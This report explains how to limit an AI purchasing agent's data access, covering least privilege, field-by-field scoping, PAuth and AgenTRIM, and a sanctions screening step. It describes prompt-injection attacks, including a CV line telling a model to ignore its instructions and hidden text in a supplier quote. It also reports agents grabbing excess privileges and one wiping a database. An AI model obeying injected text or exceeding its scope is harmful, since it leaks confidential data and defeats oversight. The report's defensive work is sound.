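# Limiting an AI agent's data access to its task: a procurement agent that sees prices but not sanctions or risk data

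## The problem and the example: a purchasing agent with a limited view

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that pursues a goal by calling tools and reading data over several steps. A company might use one to answer customers, sort invoices or buy supplies, and each of these jobs needs only some of the company's data. Limiting an agent's access to its task means deciding which data the job requires, blocking access to the rest, and naming the people who may widen the limit later. Engineers have limited ordinary software this way for half a century. Agents are harder to limit, partly because outsiders can trick them with text, and partly because an agent may infer a withheld fact from the data it is allowed to read.

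The example throughout this report is a purchasing agent that is allowed to read suppliers' prices and quotes but not the firm's sanctions-screening results or supplier risk assessments. Sanctions are legal bans on dealing with particular people, companies or countries, and firms screen their business partners to avoid breaking these bans.

### How an agent reaches company data

A language model by itself only produces text. A surrounding program, the host, connects that text to databases and email. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the sequence. The host gives the model a list of tools with a description of each. The model writes a structured request, known as a tool call, such as the name of a quote-lookup tool followed by a part number. The host carries out the request, typically by attaching a credential such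 as a password or a digital key and sending a query to the database. It then adds the answer to the text from which the model writes its next step. A purchasing agent may repeat this sequence dozens of times before it recommends a supplier.

The database receives a query and a credential. Unless someone has added a further check, it has no information about the agent's task, so a credential that gives access to the whole supplier file does so for any purpose. Telling the model to leave the risk scores alone makes it less likely to query them but doesn't change what the credential gives access to.

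Surapani and colleagues define a tool invocation as any request from the model that makes an outside system read, write, compute or send something. This includes plain lookups, which matters because the harm in the purchasing case can begin with a read that changes nothing. Surapani and colleagues also cite a survey of public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It found 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which act on the world.

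### Least privilege

Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the access its task requires, and only for as long as the task requires it. Computer scientists set out the principle in the 1970s for time-sharing machines, on which many people's programs ran side by side, and likened it to the military's "need to know". Limiting access reduces the damage a program can do when it fails, and leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. A companion principle is to start with no access and add permissions only for stated reasons, because a wrong refusal is soon noticed when it stops someone's work, while a wrong permission can go unnoticed for years.

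The most detailed official application of the rule to agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom and published with them in May 2026. According to Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, it is the five countries' first cyber security guidance specifically on agents, and it contains over 100 recommendations. The agencies tell organisations to limit an agent's rights to only the resources, operations and timeframes it needs. For a purchasing agent, the resource might be the table of valve quotes, the operation might be reading, and the timeframe might be the weeks when a tender is open. Together these make up the agent's scope. Data inside the scope are permitted data, and data that the firm deliberately keeps outside it are restricted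 data.

Designers often give agents far more access than their tasks require. The agencies' examples are a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the user who asked, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Besides carelessness, one reason is that an agent chooses its steps as it goes, often towards a loosely stated goal, so designers can't list the files it will open as confidently as they could for a conventional program. They grant broad access so that the agent won't stop halfway through a task because it lacks permission.

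### Why an agent needs less access than the employee it serves

The easiest way to set up an agent is to let it use the login of the person it works for. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, rejected this at a conference in October 2026, saying, "I would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles" (MeriTalk, 2026). He thought current models were too immature for this unless an agency has a good risk management framework and well-defended networks.

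Companies rely heavily on habit to protect data from their own staff. A buyer with access to ten years of supplier correspondence never opens most of it, and if she found notes on a fraud inquiry, she would know not to paste them into an email. But an agent told broadly to find out about a supplier may run a search and take in everything it returns. Those records are then part of the text the model uses to write its next message to that supplier.

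Agents also work fast. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* reports that an agent wiped the production database of PocketOS, a startup, in nine seconds. An agent with read-only access could go through a thousand supplier files about as fast. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that problems become harder to spot when agents act faster than humans can review. Officials disagree about how much review is feasible. At the conference where Rojas spoke, Ajay Phogat of US Customs and Border Protection said a human must always be in the loop, while Rojas doubted that agencies with shrinking staff could keep a person involved at every step. If Rojas is right, the limit on access has to stop much of what a reviewer would otherwise have caught.

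An agent can also infer facts that no single record contains by comparing records that employees in separate departments would never put together. A section below covers this problem.

Another risk is prompt injection, in which an agent reads text in a document or message as data but obeys it as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the NCSC, David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve him for interview. If the model complies, the candidate has influenced its decision without having access to the system.

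Databases once had a similar flaw, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers solved it with queries that keep commands and data strictly separate. David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix because a model doesn't separate the two internally. It receives a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next. Developers can train a model to favour its operator's instructions, mark outside text as data or filter out suspicious phrases. Each of these makes a successful attack less likely, but he thinks it quite possible that nothing will ever rule one out.

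A purchasing agent regularly reads documents written by people outside the firm. A supplier could put invisible text in a quote that tells the agent to attach its notes on rival bidders to the reply. Limiting the agent's access to the data its task requires, known as least privilege, does little to prevent this attack, but it limits what the attack can take. The agent cannot leak the firm's investigation files if it cannot reach them. It could still leak the rival bids, because it has to read those to do its job.

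David C passes on a stricter rule of thumb from an online discussion: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule suits an assistant that sorts incoming mail. But a purchasing agent that followed it fully would have no more access than the supplier whose quote it was reading. Suppliers are not allowed to see their competitors' bids, so a single agent could never compare them. A purchasing agent therefore has to break the rule, though the firm can still limit how far its access exceeds a supplier's.

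### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone with fewer rights misuses to do what they could not do themselves. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the original case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare's engineers had given the compiler permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics, but that directory also held the billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for his output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

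The compiler had the right to write to that file, and it used that right on behalf of a customer who did not. In Hardy's diagnosis, the program drew its authority from both the customer and Tymshare and had no way to indicate which it was relying on for a given write. He also points out that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong when somebody added the permission. Similarly, an agent's tools can be harmless until an administrator connects one more data source.

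Hardy proposed replacing file names with capabilities, references that both identify a file and authorise its use. The customer would give the compiler a capability for his own output file, but he couldn't direct it to the billing records because he had no capability for them. David C doubts that a similar fix exists for language models, which he calls "inherently confusable". A compiler's programmer can specify which authority applies to each write, whereas a model's next action depends on a mixture of its operator's instructions, the user's request and any text from outside. He therefore advises designers to use ordinary, predictable software to limit what the system can do, and not to use a language model where the remaining risk is too great.

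The Five Eyes agencies illustrate the pattern with a hypothetical organisation that deploys a procurement agent to handle purchase approvals and vendor correspondence. To reduce friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract files, and reviews these permissions only at deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs. An attacker then compromises a tool in the agent's workflow that had been rated low-risk, and gains all of the agent's permissions. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert. Because every action runs under the agent's identity, the audit logs look legitimate and the organisation is slow to notice.

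The damage in the scenario comes from the agent's ability to write and pay. An agent that could also read compliance files would give the same attacker the firm's suspicions about its suppliers, by the same route and with equally innocent-looking logs. Rating each tool separately would not have helped, because the attacker got in through a tool that needed no sensitive access of its own, and the damage depended on what the agent behind it could reach.

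The agencies conclude that organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and should never grant an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They suggest first considering simpler ways to handle repetitive work, including dropping low-value tasks. Until security practices and testing methods mature, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise containment and reversibility over efficiency.

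A purchasing agent only partly fits this advice. Removing its access to the investigation files makes the job much less sensitive, but bids are also confidential, and orders commit money. On a strict reading, the agencies would probably accept an agent that compares quotes and prepares paperwork but object to one that places orders on its own.

### The running example

In this invented example, a manufacturer buys valves from 1,000 suppliers. It has put 100 of them on hold, meaning nobody may buy from them until a named department releases them. Twenty of the holds concern sanctions, and the other 80 concern poor credit, quality failures or expired insurance. The manufacturer uses an agent to collect quotes, compare them and draft purchase orders, and a human buyer approves each order.

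The agent may read prices and quotes, but not sanctions-screening results, risk scores or investigation notes. A separate program runs the sanctions checks, and a later section describes how it works.

The firm restricts its records of how its own suppliers compare with sanctions lists. The lists themselves are public. The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom publish theirs, and the web text used to train a model probably included many of the names. If a director of a valve maker shares a name with a listed person, the screening software records a possible match, and someone in the compliance department has to compare birth dates and addresses to find out whether they are the same person. Until then, the record contains an unresolved match for a company that may have done nothing wrong. Other records hold conclusions that no public list contains, for example that a listed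 person owns a supplier that is not itself listed. An agent with web access could look up a supplier on the public lists, but it could not find the matches under review or the firm's own assessments there.

The firm has several reasons to keep this material from the agent. The agent writes to suppliers and could accidentally reveal an inquiry to its subject, who might then move money or rearrange the ownership papers. Some of the risk data may come from commercial providers whose licences restrict who can use it and whether the firm may feed it to a language model. Withholding the data also supports separation of duties, the practice of having one party make a decision and another check it. An agent that could see a risk score could weigh it against a discount, which would reduce the compliance department's veto to one factor in a price comparison. Wrongly suspected suppliers could also lose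 business without learning why. The agent may rank a company lower because of a "possible match" without saying so, and the buyer who approves the order would see only that another bid ranked higher.

Withholding the data makes the agent a less informed buyer. If it draws up shortlists of three, nobody checks for holds until the order is ready, and the holds fall evenly across the bidders, about 27 per cent of the shortlists will include at least one supplier from which the firm cannot buy. The true share could well be higher, since a company in financial trouble has reason to quote low to bring in cash, and a shortlist ranked by price will favour it. Checking for holds earlier can avoid much of this wasted work, but it cannot identify fragile suppliers that are under no hold. A buyer who had read the full file might pay two per cent more to avoid a firm that could fail before delivery. The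 agent will recommend the cheaper bid, so somebody with access to the file has to notice the risk.

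## Deciding which data the task needs

It is easier for a firm to decide what data a purchasing agent needs by starting from the task than by asking which databases look sensitive, because almost everything the agent could read is confidential to someone. The firm lists the decisions the task involves, identifies the fields each decision uses and who owns them, and then chooses how much of each field the agent receives. Few developers seem to go this far. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of how developers handle the risks of agent products, only nine of 35 participants described controls on both the data their agents could read and the tools they could call.

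### From decisions to fields

In a valve tender, the agent decides which suppliers to ask for a quote, which quotes meet the specification, which of those costs least, and what goes into the draft order. The compliance department decides whether the firm may deal with a supplier at all, a risk team decides how heavily the firm should depend on a fragile one, and the finance department pays. The agent can do without sanctions and credit data mainly because those data serve the other teams' decisions. A list of the agent's decisions helps identify the data it needs only if the entries are specific. If an entry is "find the best supplier", nearly all the firm's data is relevant.

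A field is a single item in a record, such as a unit price or a delivery date. The firm has to decide access field by field because one supplier table may hold the address and currency next to the bank account and the risk score. Documents are harder to restrict than tables. A PDF quote may contain the price, the payment terms, the bank details and a salesperson's mobile number. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) points out that files usually carry no access rules of their own, so an agent that can open one can read all of it. To give the price and withhold the account number, the firm has to extract the permitted fields first and let the agent read only the extract.

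*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes a way to do this with two models. A "quarantined" model, which only processes untrusted material, reads the outside document and returns particular items in a strict format. The planning model sees those items but not the document. A supplier can still lie about its price, but it can't hide instructions to the agent (a prompt injection) in a field that accepts only a number.

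Lahjouji and Colaco also count the names of tables and columns as sensitive, because they reveal what an organisation records. An agent that finds a locked column headed "fraud inquiry" can infer that the firm keeps records of fraud inquiries into its suppliers. The firm should therefore leave withheld fields out of the database description it gives the agent.

Each field also has a data owner, the person or department responsible for a data set and for deciding who may read it. Owners know things that buyers and engineers don't, such as the licence terms on purchased credit scores. But they are also biased towards refusing access. A finance department, for example, takes the blame if bank details leak but loses little if the agent picks a worse supplier. The purchasing department has the opposite incentive, so neither should decide alone. It helps if the purchasing department has to say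 which decision requires the field before the owner responds.

### The four outcomes

The owner can give the agent the field unchanged or in a coarser form, such as a yearly average in place of individual records. The owner can also have another program read the data and give the agent only the answer to a fixed question, or withhold the field entirely. Under least privilege, the owner withholds the field by default and gives more only where the decision requires it.

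For the manufacturer, the result might look like this:

| Data | Decision that uses it | Owner | Outcome | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price lists | Whom to ask for a quote | Purchasing | Give | Current list prices for the parts in the tender |
| Quotes | Which bid meets the specification and costs least | Purchasing | Give | Price, quantity, specification and delivery date, extracted from the document |
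| Orders | Whom to ask, and what to put in the draft | Purchasing | Give | Two years of orders for the same parts |
| Delivery records | Whether a promised date is credible | Warehouse | Coarser form | Share of late deliveries and average delay, per supplier |
| Payment terms | Which bid costs least | Finance | Give | Days until payment, and any prepayment |
| Bank details | None of the agent's | Finance | Withhold | Nothing |
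| Screening results | Whether the firm may buy at all | Compliance | Derived answer | At most "clear" or "hold", without a reason |
| Risk scores | How far to depend on a supplier | Risk team | Withhold | Nothing |
| Investigation notes | Whether to suspend a supplier | Compliance | Withhold | Nothing |

Bank details are the easiest data to withhold, because a draft order needs only a supplier number and the payment system can look up the account later. Giving the agent delivery records in a coarser form can hide differences between suppliers. Suppose two suppliers each made 20 deliveries and were late twice, one by a day each time and the other by six weeks. Both were late ten per cent of the time, so the agent also needs the average delay to tell them apart. Lahjouji and Colaco describe a general pattern in which an agent's answers become less useful as it redacts, abstracts or withholds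 more. A derived answer can stay more useful, but somebody has to foresee the question and maintain the program that answers it.

A firm can test whether the agent needs a data field. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this in *Aletheia* for the permissions of coding agents, to catch instruction files that ask for too much. Their program removes one permission at a time and runs the same task with and without it. If both runs produce work that passes the functional tests, the program marks the permission as unnecessary for that task. A purchasing department could rerun the agent on fifty past tenders without the delivery figures and see whether its recommendations change.

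The result would hold only for the tenders tested, so a field that matters in one purchase out of 300 will probably look useless. Removing fields one at a time also misleads when two of them carry the same information. If a supplier's price appears in both the price list and the quote, the agent can work without either one, but it needs one of them. The task then has two minimal scopes, one with the price list and one with the quote. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines this problem in published permission catalogues, including the one for Microsoft Graph, an interface to Microsoft's mail and file services. MiniScope, a system that computes a minimal set of permissions, chooses between candidates by giving each a penalty score. A firm working by hand can choose the source that would do less harm if it leaked.

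### Payment terms

Payment terms are the hardest row to settle. Suppose quote A is 100,000 euros payable in 60 days and quote B is 99,000 euros prepaid. B looks 1,000 euros cheaper. With A, however, the firm keeps its money for another 60 days, and if money costs it 8 per cent a year, the delay is worth

100,000 × 0.08 × 60/365 ≈ 1,315 euros.

On a comparable basis, A costs about 98,685 euros, about 315 euros less than B, but an agent that cannot see the payment terms picks B.

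B is cheaper only if the interest rate is below about 6.1 per cent a year, so the agent also needs the firm's cost of money, which is another field with another owner. A loss of 315 euros is small on one order, but an agent that can't see payment terms will overrate every supplier that wants cash in advance. If one of those suppliers fails before delivery, the firm may lose the whole 99,000 euros.

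The argument against giving the agent the payment terms is that they can be a clue to facts the firm withholds, since a supplier short of cash is more likely to demand prepayment. The finance department's software could instead convert each bid to a comparable price and return 98,685 for A and 99,000 for B, but this hides the terms only if the agent doesn't also see the quoted prices. An agent that has both 100,000 and 98,685 can calculate the 60 days if it knows the interest rate, and it can tell that a bid is prepaid when the two prices are equal. To hide the terms, the firm would have to withhold quoted prices from an agent whose job is to compare quotes, and have other software write the price into the order. The manufacturer in the example gives the agent the terms and accepts that they may reveal something about a supplier's finances.

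### Purpose limitation and data minimisation

The law requires a similar exercise for some of these fields. Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and not use it in ways incompatible with those purposes (purpose limitation). The data must also be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for those purposes (data minimisation). Lahjouji and Colaco describe a corresponding technique, purpose-based access control, in which the system compares the purpose of each request with the purpose for which the organisation collected the data.

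Both principles apply only to personal data, which is information about an identified or identifiable person. This includes a salesperson's name and number, the directors' birth dates that the compliance department uses to resolve a possible match, and most of what the firm knows about a supplier who trades as an individual. It does not include the list price of a valve or the credit score of a large company. The firm collected the birth dates for sanctions checks, so using them to rank bids would be a new purpose that needs its own justification. The GDPR does not protect a company's confidential bid in this way, so a firm that assessed only its personal data would leave much of the table blank.

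In *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI*, an article for the privacy association IAPP, Webber asks whether a procurement agent needs entire litigation files or whether a supplier risk score would do. Webber raises similar substitutes for other tasks, such as aggregated transaction figures without identifiers, or a yes/no identity check. Webber wants organisations to record these decisions before deployment, and to delete the data or revoke access once the purpose is fulfilled.

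Webber's question leads to giving the agent the risk score but not the full file. The manufacturer in the running example withholds the score as well. Both firms could be right, because their agents make different decisions. An agent that has to weigh supplier risk can use a score without exposing the people named in the litigation files. The manufacturer has given the job of weighing risk to someone else, and a score would let its agent weigh risk against a discount as easily as the full file would. If the manufacturer later asked its agent to propose how to split spending between two suppliers, it would have good reason to share the score and still withhold the file.

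### Deriving a scope from the wording of a task

The table covers a whole job, but a single task usually needs less data. An agent asked for three quotes on one valve does not need pump price lists. Unneeded access matters because agents often choose a wider tool when a narrower one would do. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which six of 11 agents did this more than 30 per cent of the time. Nobody will redraw the table for every request, so researchers have built systems that derive a narrower scope from the request.

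*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness in OAuth, the standard with which people let one online service act on their account at another. An OAuth permission covers a type of action, such as transferring money, without fixing the amount or the recipient, so a user who wants to send Bob 100 dollars has to permit transfers of any sum to anyone. The paper's system, PAuth, treats the task as the permission. A task might be, "If the balance of my Citi credit card is over 1,000 dollars, pay a quarter of it from my Chase account."

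1. The user signs the text digitally, and the agent's software sends it to both banks' servers.
2. On each server, a language model translates the text into a short program in a restricted form of Python. This is the only step that uses a model, and that model has no access to outside data that could contain an injection.
3. Ordinary software works through the program and extracts a rule for each tool the server owns. Chase's rule permits a transfer to the Citi card, for a quarter of the balance, if the balance exceeds 1,000 dollars.
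4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns 1,200 dollars with a digital signature, so the agent cannot alter the figure unnoticed.
5. The agent asks Chase to pay 300 dollars. Chase checks Citi's signature, repeats the calculation and accepts. If the agent asks for 301 dollars or names another recipient, Chase asks the user.

If the translation in the second step keeps failing a grammar check, the server permits nothing and every call goes to the user. Most translation errors should therefore lead to extra questions rather than unauthorised payments.

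To test PAuth, Sharma and colleagues took 95 tasks from AgentDojo, a public test framework for agents exposed to injected instructions, and added five shopping tasks. They then wrote 634 calls that departed from the tasks by changing an amount or recipient, using a tool the task didn't need, or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634. It let all 100 tasks run without interrupting the user when the researchers had spelled out every detail, but only 71 with the original wording. One original task asked the agent to add a new colleague to the "necessary" Slack channels, and the refined version named the channels. Sharma and colleagues consider the 29 interruptions correct because the original wording left details unspecified. But the user still had a legitimate task stop halfway in each case, and 29 per cent is the closest figure the paper has to a rate of wrongful refusal.

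The perfect blocking score measures how well the servers check calls, not how well the system withstands a manipulated task, because the researchers issued the bad calls directly. PAuth also assumes that the user has reviewed the text and that the text is unambiguous. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark tasks are favourable.

A purchase would test those assumptions. If a buyer writes "order the valves from the cheapest bidder", the server may translate that as the lowest quoted price. It would then approve an order for the prepaid quote B and stop one for quote A, which costs less once interest is counted. To prevent this, the buyer would have to write the interest calculation into the task. Judging whether a loosely worded quote meets a specification is harder still. PAuth represents a model's judgement as a placeholder that no value can match, so it refers the call to a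 person. PAuth also shows the full task text to every participating server, so a supplier's ordering system could read the buyer's spending limit if it took part.

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) limits which tools the agent can use at each step and doesn't try to predict its exact calls. Before deployment, the software searches the agent's code for tools, runs the agent to see what each tool does, and rewrites the tools' descriptions to match. Across 500 test agents, this inventory missed 0.3 per cent of the tools and listed none that didn't exist. The software then labels each tool's risk, which by default is high for tools that change something outside the agent and low for tools that only read.

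At each step, the agent proposes one or more tool calls. If all of them are low risk, it keeps access to every low-risk tool. If all are high risk, it gets only the tools it proposed. If the proposal mixes the two, the high-risk calls have to wait for a later step. A second model, the judge, then approves or rejects each high-risk call. The judge receives a short summary of the user's request and the progress so far, but not the agent's reasoning. If a hijacked agent proposes only a money transfer, it will get the transfer tool, and the judge is then the remaining barrier.

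Betser and colleagues tested AgenTRIM on 97 AgentDojo tasks and 629 versions of them with an attack inserted. With GPT-4o as the underlying model, the share of successful attacks fell from 24.3 to 2.3 per cent. The agent completed 77.1 per cent of tasks without an attack, up from 71.1 per cent, and 69.2 per cent under attack, up from 60.4 per cent. It took about 1.85 times as long and cost twice as much to run. The progress summary is a more likely cause of the higher completion rates than the reduced set of tools, since completion dropped significantly when the researchers removed the summary, and they had seen ordinary agents get stuck calling the same tool repeatedly.

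The study doesn't count wrongful refusals separately. The averages probably include some, because completion of banking tasks under attack fell from 76.5 to 72.4 per cent. In another trial the researchers labelled every tool high risk, and completion dropped substantially.

For a firm that wants to limit what an agent reads, the default labels are the larger problem. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on AgenTRIM used a single injected instruction to visit another website. The agent needs only a reading tool to follow that instruction, and the attack worked about half the time. Under the same defaults, a tool for reading investigation notes would be labelled low risk and available at every low-risk step. Betser and colleagues acknowledge that retrieving confidential information can be high risk, and they let each organisation change the labels. To change them, the manufacturer first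 has to decide which data are sensitive, so it still needs something like the table.

Other systems choose a scope in less detail or at a different time. *PRISM* (2026) groups tasks into roles, each with a small set of permissions, and assigns a new task to a role from its description alone. It cuts the permissions per role by 78.3 per cent and correctly predicts whether a task needs a permission 88.7 per cent of the time. Its agents complete 78.2 per cent of tasks. Progent (2025) checks each call against fixed rules about tools and their arguments. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) notes that Progent can have a language model draft these rules from the user's request. That paper's system makes a plan once, from the objective and the list of tools, and ordinary code compares later calls with the plan. It consults a reasoning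 model only about calls the code flags.

Del Rosario and colleagues similarly recommend fixing the plan before the agent reads anything from outside. The agent then gets only the tools it needs for the current step. While it is adding up costs, for example, it has a calculator but cannot send email.

### Vague and manipulated requests

All these systems start from the request, so a bad request can produce a bad scope. Suppose a buyer types, "Find a reliable valve supplier that we can safely deal with." Risk scores are relevant to "reliable" and screening results to "safely", so a model that turns this sentence into permissions could reasonably include both. The agent would then have access to restricted data without any attack on the system, and probably without the buyer meaning to ask for it.

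A supplier could cause the same result on purpose. It might email the buyer, "Before ordering, please confirm our status in your compliance records." If the buyer pastes the email into the request, the derived scope may include the records the supplier wants to learn about. PAuth's signature would not prevent this, because it proves only that the buyer submitted the text.

Current models are unreliable at drawing these boundaries even without an attacker. A second benchmark named AuthBench, separate from the one Sharma and colleagues built, asks models to write the smallest set of permissions for a task. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that frontier models tested on it both left out access the task needed and granted access it didn't. Making a model more cautious therefore won't fix both errors. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026)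 makes this point by saying that authority "is not a scalar dial". *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning* also reviews a benchmark of ten frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which took excess privileges more often when requests were incomplete, loosely defined or worded for convenience, as a busy buyer's requests often are.

Fixing the scope before the agent reads outside text closes one route of attack. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) describes a checking system, SARA, built on a related rule. Text the agent reads along the way may supply details for a task the user has authorised, such as the price in a quote, but it cannot add new authority. This would stop an instruction hidden in a quote, but it does nothing about words already in the request.

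The system can ask the user to approve the derived scope, but people approve too readily. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts. Many of those prompts were presumably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but a buyer who has approved twenty sensible requests is unlikely to examine the next one closely. The buyer may also have no authority over the data. Compliance owns the investigation notes, for example, so it should approve access to them.

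At the other extreme, *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tests a design in which reviewed files list the permitted actions and resources for each task, and the model cannot write or extend the list. This removes the risk that comes from wording, but a person must prepare every type of task. Such rules can also be too blunt. *AIRGuard* (2026), which checks each action against the current task and policy, finds that stricter checks reduce unauthorised actions but coarse policies can block legitimate ones.

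Because purchasing is repetitive, a firm can combine the two approaches. The table sets the outer limit, and a system such as PAuth or AgenTRIM may only narrow it for a particular task. Sharma and colleagues similarly distinguish standing rules from the authority for one task, so a general limit of 500 dollars per payment doesn't entitle an agent to spend 499 when its user asked it to pay 100. The firm can also replace free text with a form. A buyer who selects "compare bids" and enters a part number, a quantity and a date has fewer chances to widen the scope by accident.

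With that limit in place, an agent asked for a "reliable" supplier can at worst see every price, order and delivery figure in the table, but it can't see any risk scores.

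## Keeping sanctions checks in force when the agent cannot see the results

A firm is responsible for what its purchasing agent buys, even if the agent cannot see sanctions data. If the agent orders valves from a sanctioned company, US and UK authorities can fine the firm even if nobody there knew about the sanctions. The firm therefore needs a check that stops such orders without relying on the agent to recognise them.

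### Liability without knowledge

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that enforces sanctions, applies strict liability, which means it can penalise a breach without proving that the offender knew about it or intended it. According to Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026), a legal guide, OFAC can impose civil penalties even on a person who had no reason to know of the violation, whereas a criminal case typically requires proof that the violation was wilful or knowing. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *U.S. Sanctions Enforcement* that inexperience is no defence, though OFAC considers it when deciding how to respond. Morrison Foerster (2021) adds that companies cannot contract away their sanctions duties. A promise of compliance from the agent's vendor would therefore not protect the manufacturer from a penalty.

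The UK's counterpart is the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI). Its *Financial sanctions enforcement and monetary penalties guidance* (2026) says that, for breaches since 15 June 2022, OFSI only has to show that a breach more likely than not occurred. WilmerHale's *A New Era of Enforcement in UK Sanctions* (2026) illustrates the change with two penalties, one on a technology company in March 2026, that seem to involve payments to the same entity. Earlier payments to that entity did not count as breaches because they were made before the change to strict liability.

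OFSI's guidance puts the maximum penalty at £1 million or half the value of the breach, whichever is greater. The law firm Akin reports that in January 2026 OFSI announced it would double this to £2 million or the full value. Travers Smith's *UK Sanctions Update* notes that the guidance issued in February did not bring in the higher limit.

A firm's knowledge still affects how OFSI treats a breach. OFSI looks for neglect or wilful ignorance and considers whether the firm's controls suited its risks. It can also fine a director or manager whose neglect led to the breach. A firm that withheld sanctions data from its agent and put no other check in place would have trouble showing that it wasn't neglectful or that its controls were suitable.

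The European Union, where member states set the penalties, is more lenient on this point. Its main regulations on Russia, for example, exclude liability for anyone who did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that they were breaching the rules. This exclusion probably wouldn't help the manufacturer much, because its compliance department would have the match on file, and an authority would consider what the firm had reason to suspect, even if its software couldn't read the match.

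A firm may also have to follow several countries' rules at once. OFAC and OFSI's *U.S. and UK Economic Sanctions Authorities* (2026) explains that US sanctions apply to US people and companies and to transactions that pass through the United States. They also forbid foreigners from causing a US person to violate them. A European manufacturer that pays a sanctioned supplier in dollars may cause such a violation, because a US bank usually processes the payment.

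### Why a name check is not enough

A program that only compares suppliers' names with the public lists will miss unlisted companies that belong to a listed person. Under the 50 Percent Rule, which OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026) describes, a company falls under blocking sanctions if blocked persons together own at least half of it, directly or indirectly. If one blocked person owns 25 per cent of a valve maker and another owns 35 per cent, their combined 60 per cent is enough. According to Mondaq, OFAC began adding shares together in 2014, which brought its rule into line with the EU's. The UK's asset freezes extend to companies that a listed person owns or controls, so they may cover a company in which he has only a small shareholding if he directs it through a relative on its board.

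Owners can also give up their shares on paper only. OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) gives the example of Vladimir Potanin, a Russian billionaire who transferred a Cypriot company to four Liechtenstein foundations, each for the benefit of one of his young children. A program that added up his registered shares would have found none. OFAC nevertheless concluded that he retained an interest in the foundations, and stopped their money from moving through US financial institutions. The law firm Davis Polk sees a tension between this approach and the 50 Percent Rule, which many firms' ownership checks depend on. OFAC lists warning signs, such as a transfer to a relative shortly before the owner was sanctioned, but considers none of them decisive, so someone in compliance has to judge each case.

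The price is sometimes the best clue to a sanctions violation. In May 2026, the Indian conglomerate Adani Enterprises agreed to pay 275 million dollars to settle apparent violations of US sanctions on Iran. It had bought liquefied petroleum gas from a Dubai trader who claimed to supply it from Oman and Iraq (OFAC, 2026). Adani checked the sellers, the ships and their operators against OFAC's main list and found no matches, but the gas was Iranian. US banks processed 32 payments for it, worth about 192 million dollars.

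OFAC found that Adani had acted recklessly, so the case did not depend on strict liability. The prices were far enough below the market rate to warrant closer scrutiny. The papers for the first shipment named an Omani port that had no facilities for exporting gas in that form. Third parties had also raised concerns about the trader's cargoes at least four times.

The manufacturer could repeat this mistake by dividing its data too strictly. Its agent sees prices but not sanctions concerns, and a typical screening program checks names and owners but not prices. To fix this, the order system can attach the quote and recent prices for the same part when it sends an order for screening, and ordinary code can refer unusually cheap offers to a person. This gives compliance the price information it lacked, while the agent still receives only the result of the check.

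### Placing the check in the order path

The screening service is a separate program that checks suppliers against sanctions data and answers only "clear" or "hold". In the manufacturer's version, it also consults the register of all the firm's holds. An order passes through these steps:

1. The agent drafts an order with the supplier's number, the part, the quantity and the price. The human buyer approves it.
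2. The order system sends the order to the screening service. The agent has no access to the service, so it can neither skip this step nor make queries of its own.
3. The service looks for an existing hold and compares the supplier's name and owners with the current sanctions lists. If it finds a new possible match, it creates a hold.
4. If the answer is "clear", the order system issues the order. If the answer is "hold", or the service fails to respond, the order stops.
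5. The agent receives a short message that is the same for every kind of hold, and may propose the next-best bid.
6. The department responsible for the hold receives the reason and the full record. For a sanctions match, this is compliance.

Compliance then finds out whether the match is real. If it is, OFAC's rules may require the firm to freeze property in which the supplier has an interest, or to reject the transaction. The firm must report either step within ten business days. If an exemption or licence applies, the order can go ahead.

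Because of the freeze, a hold should stop payments, refunds and returns as well as new orders until compliance has decided what to do. If the agent responds to a stopped order by returning a blocked supplier's deposit or paying it a cancellation fee, that transfer could itself be a violation.

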